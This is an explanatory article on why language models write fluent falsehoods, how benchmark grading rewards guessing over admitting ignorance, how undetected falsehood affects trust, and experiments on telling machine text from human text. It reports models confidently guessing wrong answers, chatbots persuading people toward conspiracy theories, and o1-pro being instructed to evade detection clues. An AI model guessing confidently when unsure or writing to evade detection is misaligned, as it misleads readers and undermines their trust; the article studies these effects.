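# Fluent False Text from Language Models and Trust in Online Communication

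## How language models come to write convincing falsehoods

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people use them to draft emails, reviews, news items and answers to questions. The results usually read well, but some are false, and much of this text reaches readers unchecked.

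A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact, when no one has asked for a falsehood. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this error is quite unlike hallucination in people. Such output is also "counterfactual" in the sense of contrary to fact, not in the philosophical sense, which concerns what would have happened if things had gone differently.

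Hallucinations add to *misinformation*, which is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. If a chatbot makes up a court case and a careless lawyer cites it, the case is misinformation. It becomes disinformation if a campaigner who knows it is invented circulates it to discredit a judge.

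Trust is relevant because people now do so much of their communicating through computers, in email, posts, reviews, profiles and online news. This is called *computer-mediated communication*. It becomes *AI-mediated communication* when an AI system writes, edits or suggests some or all of a message, such as a phrase in an email or a whole restaurant review that the person posting it never read.

### Likely sentences and true sentences

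Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that come next. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. To write, the model picks a word using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Pretraining measures resemblance to the training text, so it favors true statements only indirectly, to the extent that people write more true things than false ones.

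*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may produce "Leila owns a cat". The new sentence has the same structure as the two true ones and uses words that often occur together, but it is false. The paper concludes that the underlying statistical methods are poorly suited to separating correct information from incorrect, and it lists the erosion of trust in shared information among the possible harms. The recombining that produces such errors also makes the models useful. A program that could only repeat its training text would not make this mistake, but it also could not write a new email.

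Language models learn grammar much better than they learn facts. Spelling and word order follow patterns that recur across millions of sentences, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern and may appear only once in the training text, in an obituary. A model can therefore write a polished sentence that contains the wrong date, and readers can infer almost nothing about the date's accuracy from the quality of the writing.

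### Missing facts, copied errors and orders to deceive

Language models produce false text for several reasons, and the remedies differ. A model may lack the fact, or it may have learned a falsehood from its training text. Someone may have instructed it to deceive. The tests developers use to evaluate models may also reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

Errors caused by missing facts are the easiest to demonstrate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different plausible one, and none had the right title or year.

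Their paper turns this into a mathematical bound. Split all plausible statements into a valid set *V* and an erroneous set *E*. Then set a quiz in which half the items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. A language model can take this quiz: count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of erroneous statements. The result is

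error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the quiz) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the quiz. Each erroneous statement accounts for 1/(2|*E*|) of the items, but a model gets that item wrong only if it gives the statement more than 1/|*E*| of its output. A similar count covers valid statements that fall below the threshold. The term δ measures miscalibration, which here is the gap between the share of statements above the threshold in the model's output and their share in the training text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is small too, since every person has 364 wrong dates. On facts that the training text never mentions, no model can beat chance in the quiz, so its error rate there is close to one half and the bound on its written errors approaches 100%.

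An earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) follows as a special case. When facts follow no pattern, a well-calibrated model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

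None of this makes hallucination inevitable, because the bound applies to models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could use a database of answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, provided it replied "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer. Such a reply is called an *abstention*. Some errors come from a missing skill, which better models can acquire. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly.

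Copied errors differ in that they arise when a model has learned its training text well. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) named them imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA* and wrote 817 questions to provoke them, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Across model families, the largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they were better at reproducing what people write. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who had internet access.

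These figures are out of date, and they were never a general error rate. Lin and colleagues wrote more than half of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so a model that refused every question would have scored 100%. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has since reduced this kind of error, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

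Language models also write falsehoods because someone asks them to. These are not hallucinations, and eliminating hallucination would not prevent them. Weidinger and colleagues class disinformation campaigns and personalised scams as malicious uses, separately from the harms of misinformation. An operator who wants a false story needs a model that follows instructions, and a model that can state the true story accurately may well write a more careful false one. Lin and colleagues do expect reliably truthful models to be harder to use for deception, but such models would have to avoid asserting falsehoods even on request, which is a stricter requirement than making few mistakes.

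### Why guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. But Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, encourage guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer can therefore expect 0.3 points from giving it and zero from abstaining, and even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If two models have the same knowledge, one that always guesses will score higher than one that admits uncertainty, and so look like the better model.

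Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

The remedy they propose is a penalty for wrong answers, which the test's instructions would state openly. The test sets a confidence threshold *t* and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect, from answering,

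*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying the expected score for answering, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), by (1 − *t*) shows that it is positive exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or when the model's confidence *p* exceeds the threshold *t*. A mistake loses 1 point when *t* is 0.5, 3 points when it is 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points when it is 0.9. A model that is 60% sure should answer at a threshold of 0.5, where its expected score is 0.2, but abstain at 0.75, where its expected score is −0.6. Ordinary grading has *t* = 0, so mistakes carry no penalty.

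The arithmetic is beyond dispute. It is less certain that benchmark scoring is the main reason hallucinations survive post-training, since the paper reports no experiment testing whether a change in grading reduces guessing. It reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. That fits the argument, but other features of post-training could have the same effect.

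### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test, described in its launch post *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that scores right answers +1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0. This is the penalty rule above with *t* at 0.5. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of questions on which the model guessed, out of those it failed to answer correctly (wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions).

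A hypothetical model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%. That rate applies only to the 40 questions it did not answer correctly. It gave false answers to 59% of those, about 24, and abstained on the other 16, so about 24% of all its replies were false.

Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, dropping questions that had become too easy or were already public. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private, open-answer questions, which models must answer without tools such as web search. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports results for three leading models. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

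| Model, October 2026 | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |

*Counts are rounded.*

Opus gives more right answers than Carbon, so it scores higher on plain accuracy, but it also gives more than three times as many false ones. If each wrong answer loses a point, Carbon leads by 54 to 48. The grading method therefore decides which of the two looks better, much as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

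In the newest figures, from 17 November 2026, the rate is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% in October. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more false answers in total, because a model that gets more questions right has fewer left to guess on. Only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a longer-term fall in OpenAI's rate on the older version of the test, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

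A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows much. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, from a tiny model that mostly declined to answer. Companies also don't all use the term in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model, so OpenAI's figures must measure something else.

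Everyday use also differs from a closed-book quiz. Many chatbots can search the web, and Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination, but add that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds no clear answer. Longer texts also have more chances for error, since a biography may contain dozens of claims. The AA-Omniscience figures therefore measure how readily a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of machine-written emails or articles that contain a falsehood.

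### Who wrote it, and is it true?

*Source detection* is judging whether a person or a machine wrote a message, which is separate from *veracity judgment*, judging whether the message is true. Researchers often measure veracity judgment by *discernment*, the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. Someone who believes every item, or none, has no discernment. Most people start from the *truth-default*, a tendency to believe a message unless something makes them suspicious.

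Safeguards also differ in whether they address veracity or source. A *fact-checking layer* addresses veracity by testing the factual claims in a model's draft against evidence before the draft reaches the reader. The other three address source. A *disclosure label* is a notice telling readers that AI wrote or helped write a text. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern in generated text that software with the right key can recognise. A *provenance record* is signed data, attached to the content, that states where it came from and how it was changed. Even a perfect watermark on a sentence containing a hallucinated birthday would establish that a machine wrote the sentence but would not correct the date.

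Real texts can straddle the boundaries, as when a person edits a machine's draft or one false figure sits among nine true ones. The plain cases are these:

| | What the text says is true | What the text says is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A person wrote it** | An accurate eyewitness report | An honest mistake, a rumour or a lie |
| **A machine wrote it** | A correct summary of a public document | A hallucination, a copied misconception or disinformation written to order |

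## Why undetected falsehood could lower trust in every message

Concern about language models and trust is older than the chatbots built on them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abusive posts. OpenAI released two intermediate versions in May and August, and the largest nine months after the announcement. The delay gave researchers time to work on defenses. It also gave the public time to become slightly more suspicious of everything they read, as the company thought they should.

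OpenAI watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some people discussing misuse, mostly without much technical understanding, but no large-scale misuse. The company admitted that it could not observe states and other well-resourced groups in the same way.

OpenAI was mainly worried about people who deceive on purpose. Two years later, Weidinger and colleagues extended the concern to false answers that nobody intended. They wrote that such text, at scale, may amplify distrust and undermine a society's shared ways of establishing what is true, which would in turn harm democratic decisions. They reported no measurements of these effects. The argument for them has to draw on work on deception, persuasion and evidence, some of which is hard to reconcile.

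### Belief as the default

People believe most of what others tell them. The deception researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014) that this truth-default is adaptive, because checking every statement would make conversation unworkable. People can become suspicious when, for example, a speaker has an obvious motive to lie.

The theory grew out of hundreds of experiments in which people tried to tell truths from lies. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that they were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed statements more often than they doubted them, even when warned that some were lies, so they judged truths more accurately than lies. According to UBC Press' *Duped*, the publisher's summary of Levine's book, passive belief is usually correct in everyday life because a few prolific liars are responsible for most deception.

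People's default of believing what others tell them works well only while falsehoods are rare, and language models could make falsehoods more common by making false text easy to produce. Hallucinations also lack a motive to deceive, which is what usually makes readers suspicious. For example, a reader would find no motive behind a chatbot's false claim about a professor's birthday. However, Levine developed truth-default theory for communication between people, so applying it to machine-written text is an extension.

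### How much trust a message deserves

A simple formula shows what is at stake. Let *q* be the share of messages that are false. A reader rejects a share *h* of the false messages and, by mistake, a share *a* of the true ones. The reader then accepts (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) of all messages correctly and *q*(1 − *h*) of them wrongly. The chance that an accepted message is true, which can be called warranted trust, is

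warranted trust = (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *q*(1 − *h*)]

If 200 of 1,000 messages are false, *q* is 0.2. A careful reader who rejects 90% of the false messages and 5% of the true ones accepts 760 true messages and 20 false ones, so warranted trust is 760/780, or 0.97. A reader who judges at chance rejects true and false messages at the same rate, so *h* = *a*, the terms cancel and warranted trust is 1 − *q*, or 0.80.

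A reader who judges at chance gains nothing by becoming more suspicious. If they reject half of all messages at random, their warranted trust in the rest is still 0.80, and they have rejected 400 true messages. Better discernment, measured here as *h* − *a*, does help.

| Share of messages that are false | Warranted trust, judging at chance | Warranted trust, *h* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
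| 5% | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.70 |

When readers can't detect false messages, they have reason to trust the true ones less too. For example, if a website has 400 honest restaurant reviews and 100 invented ones, and readers can't tell which are which, they should give each of the 500 a 0.80 probability of being honest, including those by people who ate there. If readers could spot the invented reviews, they would have no reason to trust the honest ones less.

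*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which equals one minus warranted trust. High school graduates saw a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. Their warranted trust was about 0.53, barely above the 0.50 they would have got by accepting every answer.

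### Good writing as evidence

A reader who can't check a claim may judge it by how well it is written. Solaiman and colleagues describe tests in which Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell asked people to rate the clarity, accuracy and believability of news stories written by GPT-2. Many participants noticed errors but explained them away, citing the story's plausibility to justify their ratings.

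Palod and colleagues tested fluent explanations more directly. When an answer came with a model-written argument for it, participants accepted 75% of right answers and about 58% of wrong ones, an increase for both. They call such explanations persuasive but not informative. The evidence for "persuasive" is stronger than for "not informative", because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones and warranted trust rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56. With 25 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer raised warranted trust slightly more, to 0.59, and lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most of any type tested, to about 47%.

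Good writing used to be reasonable evidence of care, because it took effort, and people who made the effort often checked their facts too. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about scientific research, argues that generative AI breaks this link between looking convincing and being true, and does so at almost no cost.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of messages are true, and that 60% of true messages but only 15% of false ones are well written. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a message is true by 60/15, raising them from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so a well-written message has a 94% chance of being true. If everyone then starts using a language model, and 90% of both true and false messages are well written, good writing no longer changes the odds and the chance falls back to 80%. Careful writers lose 14 percentage points of credibility even though the share of false messages has not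 changed.

A badly written message has an 80% chance of being true under the new conditions, up from 65% under the old ones, which an honest person writing in a second language might welcome. But readers are worse off because they can no longer use the quality of the writing to tell true messages from false ones. They can't easily replace it by judging whether a machine wrote the text, since most people are close to chance at that as well.

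These two effects of fluency work in opposite directions. A reader who still takes good writing as a sign of truth will believe too much machine-written text, and trust will not fall. The same reader may well stop relying on that sign later, and only then will trust fall, because the reader will trust careful human writers less.

### Calling the truth fake

Liars can also exploit awareness of fakes. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, pointed out that once people know software can fabricate a convincing recording, someone caught on a real one can claim it is fake. They called this benefit the *liar's dividend*. It grows as the public learns about fakes, so a campaign to warn people could make liars more credible. Readers then reject more true messages, and *a* in the formula rises.

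The best evidence for the effect concerns text, although Chesney and Citron had video and audio in mind. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal about a politician from a written report or video. In four of the experiments, some then saw a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, while others saw no response.

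Falsely calling a written report misinformation raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations, and even supporters of the opposing party moved in the politician's favor. The same claim about video had an effect in only one of four tests. The results on belief were less consistent. In the one experiment where participants were asked directly whether the politician "really said" the offensive words, 44% believed it when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35% to 36% after a claim of misinformation. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question showed no clear change.

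Much of this may not be new. The remaining experiment compared the claim of misinformation with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim did better than the apology, but its lead over the plain denial was too small to rule out chance, so politicians may simply gain from denying things, as they always have. The claim also did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was lower after the claim than after an apology, but an apology also confirms that the media got the story right.

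The last of the experiments took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the versions that used written reports tested a general claim that the reporting was false. They do not show whether claiming that a chatbot wrote an embarrassing email works better as an excuse than calling an embarrassing article fake news.

### Is a more accurate model more dangerous?

Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99% of the time may arguably be a greater hazard than one that is right 50% of the time, because people would rely on it heavily and its mistakes would have more serious consequences.

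A more accurate model can mislead users more often than a less accurate one if users trust it more. If the better model makes 10 errors in 1,000 answers and users accept 95% of them, it misleads users 9.5 times on average. If the worse model makes 500 errors in 1,000 answers, but users are so wary of it that they accept only 1% of them, it misleads users 5 times on average.

The result depends on users accepting only 1% of the worse model's errors. If they accept 2%, that model misleads them 10 times per 1,000 answers, which is more often than the better model does. Because the worse model makes 50 times as many errors, the better one misleads users more often only if they are more than 50 times as likely to accept any given error from it. People do not seem to be nearly so wary of the worse model. The answers in Palod and colleagues' study were exactly 50% accurate, and participants who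 saw only the answer accepted about half of the wrong ones. At that rate the worse model would mislead users about 265 times per 1,000 answers, while the better model could mislead them at most 10 times.

But counting accepted errors leaves out much of what Weidinger and colleagues meant by reliance. Total harm also depends on how many questions people ask and how harmful each accepted error is. If users are twice as likely to accept an error from the better model, ask it five times as many questions and use it for decisions where a mistake is six times as harmful, these factors multiply to 60, and the better model does more harm. The claim comes with no data on whether people behave like this, and it leaves out the benefits of the additional correct answers.

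A more accurate model can leave its user with more false beliefs and still make the user better off. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and always exposes an error, while acting on an error wastes an hour. If the model is right 50% of the time, skipping a check wastes 30 minutes on average, so a sensible user checks everything, spends 1,000 minutes on 1,000 answers and believes no falsehoods. If the model is right 99% of the time, skipping a check wastes only 0.6 minutes on average, so the same user stops checking, believes 10 falsehoods and loses 600 minutes.

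A more accurate model can do more harm than a less accurate one only if users overestimate its accuracy or if its mistakes affect someone else. Users who know the error rate and bear the consequences themselves can always keep checking the output. The second condition is common in AI-mediated communication. Someone who saves a minute by sending a model's draft unread may cause the recipient to lose an hour because of a mistake in it.

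### Errors that nobody notices

Users can correct an overestimate only if they find out about the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well users do this. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

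When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned which assistant to trust, following the consistently right one 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and the paper treats the two as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes, much as one would expect if belief is the default. The questions were deliberately hard, and students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against.

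False text can even increase trust in some conditions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory with chatbots that argued against it. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, but slightly more among people who had talked to the chatbot promoting the theory (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, against 0.37). Participants had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so the promoting chatbot was agreeing with them, which may explain the larger rise.

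A falsehood that nobody discovers can make messages less trustworthy, but readers will trust them less only if they know that false messages are common and can't tell which ones are false. They might learn how common false messages are from a correction that arrives too late, from news reports or from warnings like OpenAI's. The likely harm is that readers believe false messages before they learn this and doubt true ones afterwards.

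### The case that the fears are overblown

The best-known objection is that supply never limited how much false text people read. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, observe that misinformation was already cheap, plentiful and free to read, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small, very active group does most of the reading and seeks it out, often because its members distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. People's attention is also limited. If a model writes a million false articles that no one opens, the relevant *q*, the share of falsehoods among the messages people read, does not change.

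They give a similar answer to the worry about quality. They accept that a professional tone and scientific-looking references can make a text more credible, but argue that most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved falsehoods, and that AI can also help reliable journalists. Because misleading content is so rare by comparison, they estimate that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to have a greater effect.

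Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, restated the case with more weight on sources after the 2024 elections, in which the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not appear. Readers judge a claim partly by who makes it. Repeating a falsehood tends to make it more believable in experiments, but this effect disappears when people distrust the source. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling true news from false and err towards doubting true news.

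That is hard to reconcile with Levine's 54% and the bias towards belief he describes. The materials probably explain much of the difference. Readers can compare a news story's claims about public events with what they already know, but they often have nothing to compare with a stranger's statement about his own life. An invented hotel review or a job applicant's embellished cover letter is more like the stranger's statement, and it usually comes without a known source as well. The objection is therefore much stronger for political news than for the reviews, profiles and emails that make up a large part of computer-mediated communication.

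Hallucinations also fit poorly with an argument about demand. Someone who asks a chatbot when the polls close wants a true answer, but is already paying attention when a false one arrives. The 2023 essay largely set such errors aside, on the grounds that the tools were changing quickly and that there was no clear way for well-meaning users' mistakes to spread far enough to threaten society.

Simon and Altay (2025) acknowledge that chatbots have given wrong answers about elections, and that they state wrong answers with the same certainty as right ones. But they argue that friends, relatives and colleagues are often wrong too, and that people cope without greatly changing their political views. Developers can also make chatbots link to sources or decline certain questions. Simon and Altay concede that the harm would be greater if people spent time with chatbots instead of more trustworthy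 sources, though they think the models are probably more accurate than some of the sources people use now.

The comparison with friends is reasonable for a single mistake but weaker over time. People usually discover which friends are unreliable, whereas participants in Jones and colleagues' study did not discover that a chatbot was unreliable unless someone showed them the answers. They also followed chatbots more often than human advisors (83% of the time versus 65%).

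Simon and Altay noted early signs that chatbots persuade mainly through facts, which would give true claims an advantage, but left the question open. Jones and colleagues have since found such an advantage only among participants who were already very confident in their own answers. In the conspiracy study, participants rated the arguments for the theories higher than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 on a five-point scale).

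Simon and Altay argue that a politician's success in exploiting the liar's dividend depends mostly on partisanship and existing trust in the politician, and only marginally on technology. The small difference in effect between a claim of misinformation and a plain denial fits that view, though the gains Schiff and colleagues found among the politician's opponents fit it less well.

The two sides disagree less about trust than the word "overblown" suggests. Simon and Altay accept that people may become more skeptical of new information online, but expect them to rely more on sources they already consider authoritative, so established news outlets might lose little trust or even gain some. They also warn that alarm about AI can reduce trust in accurate news, which is close to Chesney and Citron's point about educating the public. Most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive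 media, and the 2023 essay includes the caveat that the effects could be worse elsewhere. Even where they are right, readers' extra caution would fall mainly on people without an established reputation, such as a first-time seller or an unknown eyewitness.

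## Experiments on telling machine-written from human-written text

If readers could recognise machine-written text, they could be more cautious with it and go on trusting what other people write. Researchers test this ability by showing participants a mixture of human and machine texts and asking which are which. These experiments don't measure whether participants can tell if a text is true. The mixture is usually half and half, so a participant who guesses, or who answers "human" every time, will be right about 50% of the time. To tell these cases apart, some studies also report the share of machine texts that readers catch and the share of human texts that they wrongly flag.

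### Shared but mistaken clues

People could identify GPT-2's text slightly more often than chance, but not GPT-3's. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 online workers five passages each from stories, local news or recipes, all cut off soon after 100 words. Participants were right 57.9% of the time when the machine passages came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when they came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell furthest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Participants in the GPT-3 groups called about two thirds of the passages human. They were about as confident as the GPT-2 groups, answering "definitely" roughly half the time.

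Participants gave contradictory explanations. Some attributed spelling mistakes to a careless person and others to a clumsy machine, and they disagreed in the same way about formality and clarity. They commented on form, such as grammar and style, nearly twice as often as on content. Focusing on form was a poor way to identify GPT-3's text, because GPT-3 already wrote fluently and made most of its errors in content.

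Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, obtained similar results with self-descriptions for job applications, dating sites and home rentals. Their six experiments had 4,600 participants and 7,600 profiles, some from real websites and some from language models. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source with 50% to 52% accuracy. Paying them for correct answers (51.6%) or telling them immediately whether each answer was right (51.2%) made little difference.

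But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, which suggests that they shared some mistaken ideas. The researchers therefore compared the features that made participants suspect a machine with the features that distinguished machine-written profiles from human-written ones.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers called it machine-written | Odds that a machine wrote it |
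|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical errors | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person words or mentions of family | Lower | No clear difference |

The profiles contained usable clues. The researchers asked a separate group whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They ignored the grammar answers and counted a profile as machine-written if at least one in three raters had called it nonsensical or repetitive. This rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly. Those participants noticed some of the useful clues but lost the benefit by also relying on misleading ones.

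Readers are also easier to fool because they make the same mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles participants would take for human, then used it to select machine-written profiles for new participants. The new participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

### Newer studies of ordinary readers

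Language models have improved since then, and most people have had some practice reading their output. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on text, images and voices, and found that only 2 of the 24 results on text were clearly above chance. The search covered a single database, which may miss preprints and some computer science conferences, and returned 22,541 records. Ramos screened only the 1,200 ranked most relevant, stopping when the last 100 contained nothing eligible.

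How Ramos defined "clearly above chance" matters more. The review gives each result a 95% confidence interval that uses the number of raters as the sample size, however many texts each rater judged. With *n* raters, the interval lies wholly above 50% only if accuracy is greater than

0.5 + 0.98/√*n*

To count as clearly above chance, a study with 151 raters therefore needs an accuracy of 58%, one with 20 raters needs 72%, and one with 8 needs 85%. A study with two raters would need 119%, which is impossible. The two raters in Goodman and colleagues (2025) scored 97% and 99% at identifying machine-written personal statements for a physical therapy program, but by this standard their result still does not count as clearly above chance.

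Counting raters rather than judgments is a reasonable precaution, because one person's judgments are not independent of each other and two skilled people may not be typical. But 12 of the 21 text studies in the review had 21 raters or fewer. For many of them, the finding means that the study was too small to tell whether its readers were guessing.

The larger studies are more informative, and they show weak performance. Ramos reports that in a study by Fröhnel, Santelmann and Zarnekow (2025), 151 consumers judging restaurant reviews were right 53.2% of the time. In a study by Saucier and colleagues (2026), 565 people did no better than chance at telling automated social media accounts from human ones. Accuracy was highest among these studies in Szabó, Krizsai and Deme (2026), where 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of short narratives 66% of the time.

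An experiment outside the review found accuracy in the same range. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 participants on 500 texts in ten genres, half of them human-written. After low-quality responses were removed, about 59% of the remaining 7,943 judgments were correct. That would be clearly above chance even by Ramos's strict rule, but about four in ten judgments were still wrong. Participants also leaned slightly towards answering "human", as Clark and colleagues' participants had.

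*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) firmly concludes that people cannot tell machine-written news from human-written news, but its data are too weak to support that conclusion. Participants rated news fragments on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and gave the two kinds nearly the same average score. However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw the two kinds in that proportion, they made only about 46 judgments of human writing, enough to detect only a fairly large difference.

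The reported totals are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues describe 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people who each rated at least five fragments, but five ratings per person would make 5,270 judgments. Their statistical comparison of the six language models implies 2,355 judgments of machine text alone, which is more than the stated total for human and machine text combined. The models were also old. The newest was GPT-4o, from 2024, and three were small open models. The paper reports that accuracy declined after about 30 ratings, although half the participants rated 12 fragments or fewer.

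### Readers with practice

A few people do far better than this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first asked five freelancers to read 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by GPT-4o for matching headlines. The four who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, classified almost every article correctly.

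The researchers then recruited four more people who often used language models for writing, and they did about as well. Together, the five experienced readers caught 92.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, without training or feedback. The inexperienced readers rated their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, nearly as high as the experienced group's 4.4.

Inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word, while experienced ones looked for particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but experienced readers knew the opposite was true. The experienced readers also noticed lists that always had three items, and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One of them paid attention to names, which was a useful clue because 63% of GPT-4o's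 articles and 70% of those by Anthropic's Claude included an Emily or a Sarah. Factual errors did not seem to be an important clue, so Russell and colleagues did not study accuracy.

Over five rounds, the majority vote of the experienced readers was wrong on one of 300 articles. Only one of the software detectors in the study did as well. The later rounds included paraphrased articles and articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model. In the last round, the researchers gave o1-pro a list of the clues the readers used and told it to avoid them.

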